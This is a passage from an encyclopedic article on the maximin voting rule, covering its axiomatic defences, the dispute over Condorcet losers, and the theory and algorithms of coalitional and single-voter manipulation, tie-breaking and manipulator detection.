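- Homogeneity: duplicating every ballot never makes a winner lose.
- Block preservation: adding one ballot for each possible ranking never makes a winner lose.

Any rule for two or three candidates that satisfies all of these conditions must choose its winners from among the maximin winners, though it may break maximin's ties. Anonymity is unnecessary for this result, and Condorcet consistency can replace near immunity to spoilers.

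The main case in the proof is a cycle with three different margins. The candidate with the worst defeat is never defensible, because whoever beat it has a smaller defeat. Positive involvement and Condorcet consistency therefore rule it out. They also rule out the candidate with the middle defeat if it lost to the maximin winner. If it lost to the candidate with the worst defeat instead, it is defensible, so Holliday and Pacuit construct a related election in which the maximin winner must win, then use the other axioms to show that it must also win the original one.

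Brandt and colleagues reach the same conclusion more directly in their paper on three-candidate elections. They assume Condorcet consistency, a slightly stronger form of homogeneity, and participation (immunity to the no-show paradox) for voters who judge a tie by the tied candidate they like best. With three candidates, every rule that satisfies these conditions must choose from the maximin winners. Participation therefore largely replaces several of the axioms that Holliday and Pacuit use.

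Adding continuity leaves only maximin. Continuity means that if one copies an electorate enough times, a fixed group of extra voters can break ties but cannot make a losing candidate win. Leximin fails this condition because it breaks some of maximin's ties, and a small group of extra voters can make the candidate who lost the tie-break win, however many times the electorate is copied.

Even with three candidates, a candidate who wins or ties in each of two districts can lose under maximin when the districts are combined. Suppose one district has two voters with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, so all three candidates tie. A second district has two voters with the ranking ACB and one with CAB, so A wins. In the combined electorate, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4 and wins. Every Condorcet-consistent rule has some failure of this kind once there are eight voters, but Brandt and colleagues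 found a way of breaking maximin's ties that avoids it with up to seven. They also cite a result by Sophie Heilmaier that, in very large three-candidate elections, maximin fails in this way for only 0.37% of the pairs of profiles that share a winner.

### The dispute over four or more candidates

Brandt and colleagues stress that their case for maximin applies only to elections with up to three candidates. Some rules that agree with maximin in those elections never elect a Condorcet loser, however many candidates run. One is Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest majority in every cycle and elects whoever is then unbeaten.

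Maximin still satisfies all of Holliday and Pacuit's axioms with four or more candidates, while Split Cycle, ranked pairs and the other alternatives they compare each fail at least one. It is not known whether the axioms still force the choice of a maximin winner. Holliday and Pacuit did prove that if a rule satisfies the axioms and depends only on how the margins rank by size, it must sometimes elect a Condorcet loser, which is the feature of maximin that critics most dislike.

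Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proved a more general result, which gives maximin's defenders their best reply. It adds the requirement of resolvability: for any candidate in a tie, there must be some single extra ballot that would make that candidate the only winner. Four well-known rules each fail one of the four requirements:

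| Rule | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Never elects a Condorcet loser | Positive involvement | Resolvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Borda | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maximin's last "yes" holds only if the extra voter may rank candidates as equal. If she must rank them strictly, leximin satisfies the requirement but maximin does not.

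Holliday showed that no rule can meet all four requirements once there are five candidates. The same is true if independence of clones replaces the ban on electing Condorcet losers. Fixing either fault therefore means giving up something else in the table.

A critic of maximin could still prefer Split Cycle and accept more ties. With four candidates, no majority ties and no two majorities of equal size, there are 1,920 essentially different ways for the pairwise contests to turn out. Holliday's earlier paper found that Split Cycle leaves two winners in 104 of them, while maximin always leaves one. These patterns are not equally likely in real elections, so the figures do not measure how often Split Cycle would need a tie-break, but they do suggest that the extra ties are a modest drawback.

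Darlington argues that a Condorcet loser can be the best choice. He places the candidates and voters from Felsenthal's example in a space with three policy dimensions, so that each voter ranks nearer candidates higher. The Condorcet loser, D, has an average distance from the voters of about 42, while every other candidate's is at least 77. The example shows that a good compromise candidate can narrowly lose every pairwise contest, but because Darlington chose the positions, it doesn't show that Condorcet losers are usually good compromises.

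His simulations are better evidence. He compared maximin with Schulze's rule, which never elects anyone outside the Smith set. In one set of 100,000 elections, the voters were a random sample, so the whole population's Condorcet winner might not beat every rival among them. Exactly one of the two rules elected that candidate in 5,721 elections, and it was maximin in 82% of them. The simulated voters were sincere and came from a population with a clear centre, which favours a rule good at finding centrists.

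The objections about Condorcet losers, the Smith set, clones and abstention do not apply when there are only three candidates. Edward Foley and Eric Maskin's proposal to use maximin in American general elections with three finalists therefore avoids them, but the primary that selects those finalists would need a separate defence.

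## When a coalition has no manipulation to find

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that voters can manipulate maximin in some elections. In others, no group of voters can gain by lying. In those elections, it doesn't matter how hard a manipulation is to compute or how much the voters know.

An election is coalitionally manipulable if some group of voters could change their ballots, while everyone else votes sincerely, and elect a candidate they all prefer to the sincere winner. The group can be any size, and its members need not all cast the same ballot.

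Leaving exact draws aside, an election is manipulable in this sense whenever the sincere winner is not the Condorcet winner. A majority then prefers some other candidate d to the winner, and d wins if that whole majority ranks d first. In the nine-voter election, D won although five voters prefer A to D. If all five had ranked A first, A would have beaten every other candidate and won.

### Burying the Condorcet winner

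Suppose c is the Condorcet winner and some voters prefer d to c. They need d's maximin score to overtake c's. They already rank d above c on their sincere ballots, so they can't raise N(d,c). Since d's score is its smallest pairwise count, it can't exceed N(d,c), which is less than half the electorate.

The coalition therefore has to lower c's score to that level by making c do badly against some third candidate e, since its members already vote against c in the contest with d. They do this by ranking e above c whatever they think of e, which is called burying.

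Suppose 100 voters have these preferences:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 45 | B A C |
| 35 | A B C |
| 20 | C A B |

A beats B by 55 to 45 and C by 80 to 20, so A is the Condorcet winner. The 45 voters who rank B first can't improve B's score of 45, but they can switch from BAC to BCA. A's count against C then falls from 80 to 35, and B wins:

| | Score with sincere ballots | Score after burying |
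|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 35 |
| B | 45 | 45 |
| C | 20 | 20 |

C gains 45 votes against A, but its score stays at 20 because its worst result is against B, whom the buriers still rank first. Only 36 of the 45 voters would have to bury A, since A's count against C would then be 44, just below B's score.

The definition assumes that everyone else votes sincerely, but here the other voters could respond. If the 20 voters who rank the candidates CAB anticipated the plan and put A first, A would beat C by 55 to 45 and win again. If A's 35 supporters instead retaliated by burying B, with the ballot ACB, C would beat A by 65 to 35 and B by 55 to 45. C would then win, although 80 of the 100 voters think C is the worst candidate.

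Suppose the first two groups trade sizes, so that 35 voters rank BAC, 45 rank ABC and 20 rank CAB. A still wins under sincere voting. If all 35 of B's supporters bury A, its count against C falls from 80 to 45. A's score is then 45, still above B's 35. A keeps its lead because 45 voters rank it above both rivals and have no reason to help B.

### Pair-safe winners

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, turns this reasoning into a general test. He calls c a pair-safe Condorcet winner if, for all opponents d and e, including the case where d and e are the same candidate,

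(number of voters who rank c above both d and e) > N(d,c).

The test makes maximin immune to coalitions of every size:

1. When d and e are the same candidate, the condition becomes N(c,d) > N(d,c). So c beats every opponent, and maximin elects it when everyone is sincere.
2. Suppose a coalition tries to elect d instead. All its members prefer d to c, so everyone who prefers c to d still votes sincerely.
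3. For any opponent e, c therefore keeps at least the votes of those who rank it above both d and e. By the condition, this is more than N(d,c), so c's new score is also more than N(d,c).
4. No member of the coalition can add to d's count against c, so d's new score is at most N(d,c).

So d finishes behind c, and no tie-breaking rule can make d win. The coalition may manage to elect someone else, but that would not achieve the goal of electing d. The same argument applies to whichever candidate the coalition hopes to elect.

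With three candidates, ranking c above both opponents means ranking it first. Candidate c therefore passes the test if, for each rival, more voters rank c first than prefer that rival to c. In the first 100-voter election, A fails because only 35 voters rank it first, while 45 prefer B to A. Swapping the group sizes gives A 45 first places, more than the 35 voters who prefer B to A or the 20 who prefer C to A. A is then safe, even without a majority of first places.

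The pairwise table determines the maximin winner, but in general it isn't enough to tell whether that winner is pair-safe. That depends on how many voters rank c above both d and e on the same ballot.

The proof relies only on the fact that, under maximin, d cannot win when all of c's counts are higher than N(d,c). Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule share this property, so a pair-safe winner makes them immune too. Young's rule lacks it, but Durand proves by a longer argument that a pair-safe winner makes that rule immune as well.

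#### When a candidate fails the test

A winner who fails the test may still be safe. Durand gives an example with 11 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | B A C |
| 4 | A C B |
| 2 | C A B |

A beats B by 6 to 5 and C by 9 to 2. Only four voters rank A above both rivals, while five prefer B to A, so A is not pair-safe. If those five bury A by voting BCA, A's score falls to 4, below B's score of 5. But C now beats A by 7 to 4 and B by 6 to 5, so the winner is C, which those five voters sincerely rank last.

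No other ballots would help them. The six voters outside the coalition all rank B last, so B loses to both A and C however the five vote. The number of voters is odd, so A and C cannot tie, and whichever beats the other is the Condorcet winner. The two voters who prefer C to A have even less power, because at least four voters rank A above any given rival, while C can get at most two votes against A.

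The test compares c with d and leaves out d's results against everyone else. Burying can work only if there is a third candidate whom the buriers can make strong against c and who is still weak against d. In the first 100-voter election, C is ideal for this because it loses to B by 20 to 80. In the 11-voter election, C beats B, so anything that lifts C above A makes C the winner.

#### A condition that protects every Condorcet-consistent rule

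A stricter condition, the existence of a resistant Condorcet winner, prevents manipulation under every Condorcet-consistent rule. A candidate c is a resistant Condorcet winner if, for any two opponents d and e, more than half the voters rank c above both. No matter how the voters who prefer d to c vote, c still beats every opponent and remains the Condorcet winner.

In the second 100-voter election, A is pair-safe but not resistant, since only 45 voters rank it above both rivals. Maximin is immune there, but Black's rule is not. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. If the 35 supporters of B bury A, C beats A by 55 to 45 and the majorities form a cycle. B then wins under Black's rule with a Borda score of 115, against 110 for A and 75 for C.

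### A threshold of one in seven

How often a winner is pair-safe depends on the electorate. The simplest model, impartial culture, draws every ballot uniformly at random from all possible rankings. K. H. Kim and F. W. Roush proved in 1996 that under this model the probability that a maximin election is coalitionally manipulable tends to 1 as the number of voters grows. They found the same for plurality, Borda and every other rule that awards points by position, except veto. Impartial culture is therefore of little use for comparing how well these rules resist coalitions. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) prove in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* that the limit for instant runoff, by contrast, is below 1 for any number of candidates.

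Durand uses the Perturbed Culture model, which Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1967. It favours one reference ranking, with candidate 1 first, candidate 2 second and so on. Each voter independently has this ranking with probability θ, and otherwise has a ranking drawn uniformly at random. The model is therefore the same as impartial culture when θ is 0, and every voter has the reference ranking when θ is 1.

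In a large electorate with θ above 0, candidate 1 is almost certain to be the Condorcet winner. To find out when it is also pair-safe, one can work with the expected share of voters who hold each preference. The voters with the reference ranking all place candidate 1 above any two opponents d and e. Among the random voters, each of the three is equally likely to come out on top, so a third of them place candidate 1 above both. Half of the random voters prefer d to candidate 1, and nobody with the reference ranking does. Candidate 1 is therefore pair-safe when

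θ + (1 − θ)/3 > (1 − θ)/2.

Subtracting (1 − θ)/3 from both sides gives θ > (1 − θ)/6, or θ > 1/7. As the electorate grows, the actual shares approach the expected ones, so the probability that maximin is manipulable tends to 0 when θ > 1/7.

Below 1/7, candidate 1 is almost certain not to be pair-safe, but this alone doesn't prove that a manipulation exists, as the 11-voter election showed. Durand supplies one. Everyone who prefers candidate 2 to candidate 1 puts 2 first and 1 last, with the others in numerical order. The expected scores, as shares of the electorate, are then:

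| | Score after burying | When θ = 0.1 | When θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | θ + (1 − θ)/3 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Candidate 2 | (1 − θ)/2 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Any other candidate | at most (1 − θ)/3 | at most 0.30 | at most 0.27 |

Candidate 2 wins when θ is 0.1 and loses when it is 0.2. If θ were exactly 1/7, candidates 1 and 2 would both score 3/7. The sincere contest between them would be 4/7 to 3/7, so in this model a Condorcet winner needs about 57% against each rival to be safe from burying.

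With finitely many voters, the probability of manipulability falls gradually as θ rises. The fall becomes steeper as the number of voters grows, and in the limit the probability drops from 1 to 0 at a threshold value of θ. On either side of the threshold, the probability approaches its limit exponentially fast.

### Other rules in the same model

The threshold for maximin is 1/7 for any number of candidates from three upwards, because the pair-safe condition never involves more than three candidates at a time. For many other rules, the threshold rises with the number of candidates, m:

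| Rule | Threshold | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Plurality with a runoff | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Copeland | 1/4 for m ≥ 5 | depends on ties | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

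A lower threshold is better, since the rule then becomes safe with less agreement among the voters.

The result for instant runoff comes from an earlier paper, *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025). It defines a super Condorcet winner as a candidate c who has an above-average share of first places in every group of candidates that includes c. When k candidates remain in the count, c therefore has more than 1/k of the first places. If another candidate d also remains, the voters who prefer d to c can't reduce c's share, because none of them would have ranked c first among the remaining candidates anyway. So c is never last while d remains, and d can't outlast c. Under Perturbed Culture, candidate 1's expected share of first places among k candidates is θ + (1 − θ)/k, which is above 1/k whenever θ > 0.

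Under plurality, everyone who prefers candidate 2 to candidate 1 can vote for 2, which gives it (1 − θ)/2 of the votes. Candidate 1 gets only its first-place votes, θ + (1 − θ)/m. With three candidates, this is the same comparison as for maximin, so the thresholds are equal. With more candidates, each gets a smaller share of the random voters' first places, and plurality becomes easier to manipulate.

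Copeland's rule counts wins and ignores their size, so a coalition for candidate 2 only has to turn candidate 1's victories over the other candidates into defeats. It can do so when θ + (1 − θ)/3 is below 1/2, that is, when θ is below 1/4. Under maximin, those defeats must also be worse than candidate 2's defeat by candidate 1, which is harder to arrange. Under Borda, candidate 1 loses points in every contest where the coalition buries it, so its total loss grows with the number of candidates.

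Instant runoff has the best threshold in the table, but it is not monotonic and can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Durand asked which rule to choose if one insists on properties like these. Maximin and the three rules that share its threshold do best among the rules in the table that always elect the Condorcet winner. A hybrid that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and uses instant runoff otherwise does better, at least with three candidates, where its threshold is 0.

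### Film ratings and American elections

Researchers have compared rules on real ballots since at least 1984, when John Chamberlin, Jerry Cohen and Clyde Coombs studied five presidential elections of the American Psychological Association. Instant runoff was among the most resistant rules in that study and in many later ones, on both real and simulated preferences. Earlier simulations had also shown that maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule behave alike. The thresholds offer an explanation for both findings, and Durand tested them on two collections of data:

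- The Netflix collection has 2,243 sets of film ratings, with between 1,000 and 91,880 viewers treated as voters and the films as candidates. Durand made five versions of each, breaking ties between equal ratings at random, for 11,215 profiles in all.
- The FairVote collection has 162 American political elections with between 1,560 and 299,107 voters. Many voters ranked only some of the candidates, so he completed their rankings at random, in 62 different ways for each election. This gave 10,044 profiles.

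Both cover elections with 3 to 11 candidates. For each profile and rule, the Python package SVVAMP searches for a coalition that can manipulate the result and classifies the profile as manipulable, immune or undecided. Finding the smallest coalition that can manipulate maximin is computationally hard, so the package can use a fast approximation accurate to within a factor of 5/3. For most rules, it left few profiles undecided.

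Coalitions could manipulate far fewer of the FairVote profiles than of the Netflix profiles. Part of the difference comes from resistant Condorcet winners, which exist in 41% of the FairVote profiles and 7% of the Netflix profiles. Maximin's manipulation rate therefore cannot exceed 59% on the FairVote data or 93% on the Netflix data. Instant runoff's manipulation rate stayed below 12% on the Netflix data, whatever the number of candidates.

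Among profiles with at least five candidates, the rates for maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze and Young differed by less than half a percentage point in each collection. They closely matched the share of profiles without a pair-safe Condorcet winner. Cases like the 11-voter election, where the winner fails the test but is safe anyway, must therefore be uncommon in these data. In the FairVote elections, when a coalition could manipulate maximin, it could do so with a simple tactic, either casting identical ballots or having each member move d to the top and c to the bottom.

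The thresholds also predicted how the rules would compare as the number of candidates changed. Maximin and plurality had similar rates with three candidates, and plurality did worse with more. Plurality with a runoff was safer than maximin with few candidates but lost its advantage between seven and eight, slightly earlier than the nine that the formula predicts. With five candidates, the predicted order of the rules was close to the observed order in both collections, although the rates themselves were very different.

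Durand's results for Viennot's rule suggest that the model's threshold has predictive value of its own, even though the pair-safe condition could explain why maximin and its relatives have similar manipulation rates. Viennot's rule repeatedly takes the two candidates with the fewest first places and eliminates the one who loses head to head. A pair-safe winner doesn't make this rule immune to manipulation, but the rule has the same threshold as maximin, 1/7, for a different reason. Its manipulation rates turned out to be very close to maximin's.

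Durand acknowledges that the model is deliberately unrealistic. Its predictions are less accurate for Bucklin's rule, which uses candidates' median ranks, and for Coombs's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places. It also doesn't explain why veto and a related elimination rule had almost identical rates. Durand leaves out rules that use ratings or approvals instead of rankings. The data are also imperfect, because film ratings are not votes and part of each FairVote profile is random. These problems matter less for comparing rules on the same ballots than for estimating how often maximin would be manipulable in real use.

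### How many voters a coalition needs

The coalitions considered so far could include everyone who prefers d to c. In a city election, tens of thousands of people might have to agree to cast insincere ballots. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau suggest that coalitional manipulability is better seen as a measure of regret after a sincere vote than as a forecast of strategic voting. In the first 100-voter election, B's 45 supporters would see from the published ballots that they could have won by voting differently.

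Under impartial culture, much smaller coalitions often suffice. With 10,000 voters, each pairwise count is typically within about 50 of 5,000. The leading candidates' scores are therefore close together, and a few hundred buriers can usually change the winner. The typical gap between those scores grows with the square root of the number of voters, so it shrinks as a share of the electorate.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein, and later Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer, showed that √n is the critical coalition size for a wide range of rules. A coalition much smaller than √n almost never has any influence, while a much larger one can almost always elect anyone it likes. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2013) proved that for coalitions of size k√n, the probability of success rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as k increases. Their result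 covers generalized scoring rules, a broad family that includes maximin.

*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) shows that, under impartial culture, the probability that some coalition of at most B voters can manipulate an election with n voters is of order B/√n, until B reaches about √n. The lower bound holds for every Condorcet-consistent rule and the upper bound for every generalized scoring rule, so both apply to maximin. For a fixed B, the probability falls roughly tenfold when the electorate becomes 100 times larger. The formula omits a constant factor, so it doesn't give the probability for any particular election.

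This is compatible with Kim and Roush's result that almost every large maximin election is manipulable under impartial culture. They put no limit on the size of the coalition, whereas Xia's probability shrinks to 0 if B is fixed. The rate is the same for many standard rules, so it is little help in choosing between them.

The results of Mossel and colleagues apply only if every candidate has a real chance of winning, however large the electorate. Perturbed Culture fails this condition when θ is above 0, because candidate 1 almost always wins. A successful coalition must then grow in proportion to the electorate. Candidate 1's expected count against a third candidate e exceeds candidate 2's count against candidate 1 by θn, so at least θn voters must bury candidate 1 below e. Only voters who sincerely rank 2 above 1 and 1 above e can contribute, and there are about (1 − θ)n/6 of them. That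 is enough only if θ is below 1/7, the same threshold as before. With 100,000 voters and θ = 0.1, at least 10,000 of some 15,000 suitable voters would have to take part. A party might manage this by telling its supporters how to vote, but it is unlikely to happen spontaneously.

A single voter can rarely manipulate a large election, but when she can, lying can help her a great deal. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit as the number of extra copies of her sincere ballot needed to get her an outcome at least as good. Under maximin with m candidates and n voters, this number is roughly (m − 2)n/(m − 1) in the worst case. With four candidates and 1,001 voters, one lie can achieve as much as about 667 extra sincere votes.

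## How one voter finds a manipulation

To find out whether she can make a candidate p win under maximin, a single voter who knows all the other ballots can use the greedy algorithm of Bartholdi and colleagues. It fills her ballot from the top down and never goes back on a choice:

1. Put p first.
2. Look for a candidate who could take the next place and still finish with a lower score than p. Put any such candidate there.
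3. Repeat step 2 until the ballot is full. If no remaining candidate qualifies at some point, stop and answer "impossible".

This is the unique-winner version. In the original co-winner version, a candidate also qualifies by finishing level with p.

### Scores on a half-finished ballot

Step 2 needs a candidate's final score before the ballot is complete. Under maximin, that score is already fixed. From here on, let N(x,y) count only the other voters. When the manipulator places x, the candidates already on her ballot are above x, and all the others will end up below it in some order. Her ballot therefore adds one to x's count against each unplaced candidate and nothing to its count against each placed one. The final score of x is the smallest of these numbers:

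- N(x,y), for each y already on the ballot
- N(x,y) + 1, for each y not yet on it.

The order of the candidates below x makes no difference.

The worst opponents of a candidate x are those against whom x has its smallest count from the other voters. The new ballot adds one to x's score if it ranks x above all of them, and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. Ranking p first therefore always raises p's score by one, and no ballot can lower a rival's score.

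If any rival was ahead of p before the manipulator voted, p cannot win alone. Otherwise, the algorithm only has to place each rival who was level with p below one of that rival's worst opponents. Rivals who were behind p are harmless anywhere on the ballot.

### An example with four candidates

Eight voters have cast these ballots:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | B D C A |
| 2 | C A B D |
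| 1 | A B D C |
| 1 | B D A C |
| 1 | C A D B |
| 1 | D C A B |

Their pairwise counts are:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Score | Worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | C |
| B | 3 | – | 4 | 6 | 3 | A |
| C | 6 | 4 | – | 3 | 3 | D |
| D | 4 | 2 | 5 | – | 2 | B |

A ninth voter's sincere ranking is ABCD. If she submits it, C wins with a score of 4. She can't make A the only winner, because A starts behind both B and C, so she tries B.

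With B in first place, its score will be 4. C doesn't qualify for second place, because D is not yet on the ballot, so C would also finish with 4. A would finish with 3 and D with 2, so she can choose either. If she chooses A, C still doesn't qualify for third place, so D goes there. C goes last, with a score of 3, and B wins.

A more careless voter might move B to the top and leave the rest of her ranking alone:

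| Ballot | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD (sincere) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | C wins |
| BACD (careless) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | B and C tie |
| BADC (greedy) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B wins |

The voter gives B an extra point by moving it above A, the opponent B does worst against. She must also rank C below D, the candidate she likes least, to stop C from gaining a point.

### Why the greedy choice is safe

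The algorithm sometimes has several candidates to choose from, as it did for second place in the example. Its choice can't prevent it from finding a manipulation later, because placing more candidates above x can only lower x's score or leave it unchanged.

Suppose the algorithm gets stuck even though some ballot L would make p win. Let U be the set of candidates it has not placed, and let u be the member of U ranked highest on L, so the algorithm has already placed every candidate above u on L. If it placed u next, all of those candidates would also be above u on the greedy ballot, so u's score would be no higher than on L. Because p is first on the greedy ballot, p's score is at least as high as on L, where p outscores u. So u would score below p and could take the next place, which contradicts the assumption that the algorithm is stuck.

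With n voters and m candidates, filling the ballot takes at most about m³ steps, on top of the nm² for the pairwise table. The ballot has m places, each place has at most m candidates to test, and each test checks fewer than m counts. For 20 candidates, filling the ballot takes fewer than 8,000 checks.

Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon point out in *Ties Matter* that a voter only needs to run the algorithm for the candidates she prefers to the sincere winner to find her best manipulation. Here, she runs it for A and then B.

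Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the method works not only for maximin but for any rule that elects the candidate with the highest score, provided that a candidate's score cannot rise when fewer candidates are below it on the manipulator's ballot. Plurality, Borda and Copeland qualify. A weighted sum of the Borda, Copeland and maximin scores also qualifies, so mixing these rules does not make manipulation hard. The chess tie-break that they proved hard to manipulate violates the condition. It scores a candidate by the strength of the opponents that candidate has beaten, so rearranging the candidates below a given candidate can change that candidate's score.

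The algorithm needs the full pairwise table of the other votes, but not the ballots themselves. A voter who knows only part of each ballot faces a different problem, which can be much harder.

### Fixed ways of breaking ties

A single vote can change the winner only in a close election, so ties matter more here than usual. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, note that requiring the manipulators' candidate to be the unique winner is equivalent to breaking every tie against the manipulators.

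The greedy algorithm also works with any fixed order for breaking ties. A rival who comes before p in that order must finish below p, while a rival who comes after p may tie with p. In the example, suppose ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. The ninth voter can then elect A, her real favourite, with the ballot ABDC. A, B and C tie with 3 points each, D has 2, and A wins.

### Tossing a coin

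Officials often settle ties by lot. If every tied candidate has the same chance, the voter's ranking is no longer enough to determine her best ballot. The usual assumption is that she gives each candidate a number, called a utility, and wants the highest expected utility. In the example, BADC elects B for certain, while ABDC gives A, B and C a one-third chance each. Suppose her utilities are 1 for A, b for B and 0 for C, with b between 0 and 1. Her expected utility is b from BADC and (1 + b)/3 from ABDC, so she should choose BADC if b is more than 1/2 and ABDC if it is less.

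#### When only one candidate matters to her

Obraztsova and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for a voter who assigns utility 1 to one candidate, p, and 0 to everyone else. She puts p first and ranks the others so that as few as possible tie with p. If p starts two or more points behind the leader, p cannot win.

Otherwise, the algorithm draws an arrow to each candidate from each of its worst opponents. In the example, the arrows run from A to B, B to D, D to C and C to A. If she cares only about A, she can start at A and follow the arrows to get the ballot ABDC. Every candidate after A is then below its worst opponent and gains nothing. A gains a point and ties with B and C, which started one point ahead, so its chance of winning is 1/3. The ballot ADBC would let D gain a point and join the tie, reducing A's chance to 1/4.

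In other elections, a group of rivals may have arrows leading back and forth among them and none coming in from outside. Whichever member the voter ranks highest will then be above all its worst opponents and gain a point. If every member started one point ahead of p, one of them will finish ahead of p, so p cannot win. If a member started level with p, she can rank that candidate first in the group, which adds one more candidate to the tie. The algorithm finds these groups by merging each closed loop of arrows into a single point and continuing with the smaller diagram. Obraztsova and colleagues proved that the resulting ballot minimizes the number of tied candidates.

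#### When she wants to stop one candidate

Obraztsova and Elkind, in *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking*, reversed these utilities, so that the voter assigns 0 to one candidate, w, and 1 to all the others. They proved that deciding whether she can reach a given expected utility under maximin is NP-complete.

In this construction, w starts one point ahead of every other candidate, and no ballot the voter casts can keep it out of first place. She does best by bringing as many candidates as possible into a tie with w. If r others tie with w, her expected utility is r/(r + 1).

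This is harder than keeping candidates out of a tie. The voter can stop x from gaining a point by ranking just one of its worst opponents above it, but to give x a point she must rank it above all of them. Suppose three candidates form a loop in which each is the next one's worst opponent. Any ballot ranks at least one of them below its worst opponent, so at most two can gain a point, and her expected utility is at most 2/3. Without the loop, all three could join the tie, for an expected utility of 3/4.

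In general, a set of candidates can all gain a point only if the arrows between them contain no loop. Finding the largest such set means removing as few candidates as possible so that no loop remains, which is the feedback vertex set problem, a standard NP-complete problem. The reduction can start from almost any diagram of arrows, because one can choose the pairwise margins freely and then construct ballots to match.

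The result is about finding the best ballot, and a good one may be easy to find. In this construction, the voter can guarantee an expected utility of at least 1/2 by ranking w last and any other candidate first. If she has found a ballot that ties 20 candidates with w, tying a 21st would raise her expected utility only from about 0.952 to 0.955.

#### Between the two cases

Zuckerman and Rosenschein (2012), in *Manipulation with Randomized Tie-Breaking under Maximin*, studied voters who assign utility 1 to k candidates and 0 to the rest. The easy case above has k = 1, and the hard case has k = m − 1. They found an algorithm whose running time is on the order of

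k! · k² + (n + m)m².

The voter puts the highest-scoring candidates among the k she favours at the top of the ballot and uses the arrow method for everyone else. She then tries every order of those top candidates to find the one that lets the most of them gain a point. There are at most k! orders, which is 120 for five candidates but about 1.3 trillion for 15. The problem is therefore manageable when she favours only a few candidates, however many others are running. It is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that only the part of the running time that depends on k grows faster than a polynomial.

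Zuckerman and Rosenschein also identified a case in which she can skip this search. Suppose two of the top candidates, x and y, are each other's worst opponents. They have the same score, s, so N(x,y) and N(y,x) both equal s, and there are 2s other voters. For any other pair of top candidates, the two counts are each at least s and add up to 2s, so both are exactly s. All the top candidates are therefore one another's worst opponents. Whichever she ranks first gains a point and the others do not, so every order is equally good.

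### Other ways of breaking ties

Officials could instead draw one of the ballots at random and elect whichever tied candidate it ranks highest. Debian and Wikimedia have used this method with Schulze's rule. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013), in another paper called *Ties Matter*, showed that under Borda, manipulation by one voter is NP-complete with this method but easy when a tied candidate is drawn at random. They left the question open for maximin.

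They also simulated Borda elections with one manipulator. Ties occurred in only 2% to 4% of them, and in almost 99% of those cases the same ballot was best under both random methods. Those figures may not carry over to maximin, but they suggest that a voter would rarely need to solve the hard version of the problem.

A specially designed tie-breaking rule can also make maximin hard to manipulate. Obraztsova and colleagues constructed one that treats the set of tied candidates as a logical formula together with a proposed solution. A particular candidate wins the tie only if the solution is correct, so a voter who wants to elect that candidate may have to solve the formula. The rule is easy to run, but the difficulty of manipulation comes entirely from the tie-break, and an electorate seems unlikely to accept such a rule.

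### Looking for manipulators after an election

An election authority might want to solve the reverse problem and use the ballots to find out who could have voted strategically. In *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections*, Dey, Misra and Narahari (2018) call a voter a possible manipulator if her true ranking could be different from the one she submitted and would have given her a reason to lie. If x won, that true ranking must place x above some candidate y who would have won if she had submitted it.

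In the example, suppose the authority sees the nine ballots, which elected B, and suspects the voter who cast BADC. She is a possible manipulator because, if her true ranking were ABCD, an honest vote would have elected C, whom she would like less than B.

The voter who cast DCAB had nothing to gain by lying. Without that ballot, B has 4 votes against A and more against C and D, while A, C and D have 4, 3 and 1 votes against B, respectively. If the voter's true ranking placed B above A, an honest ballot would have given B at least 5 points and A at most 4. If it placed B above C or D, B would have had at least 4 points and that candidate at most 3. An honest ballot therefore could not have elected any candidate the voter ranked below B.

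Dey and colleagues proved that one can check a single suspect efficiently under maximin. The authority is looking for a ranking that elects y but keeps y below x. Since y can't go first, the greedy algorithm needs some changes. Their method tries each position for x, with y immediately after it, and each possible combination of final scores for the two. It then fills the remaining places greedily, putting worst opponents above x or y where the chosen scores require it. The number of combinations grows only polynomially with the number of candidates.

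A positive result does not prove that the voter lied, because someone whose true ranking is BADC would cast the same ballot. Dey and colleagues suggest that repeated positive results over many elections could be useful evidence, but a voter who sincerely held the same unusual views each time would produce the same pattern. A negative result is more conclusive, at least for ruling out that the voter manipulated alone.

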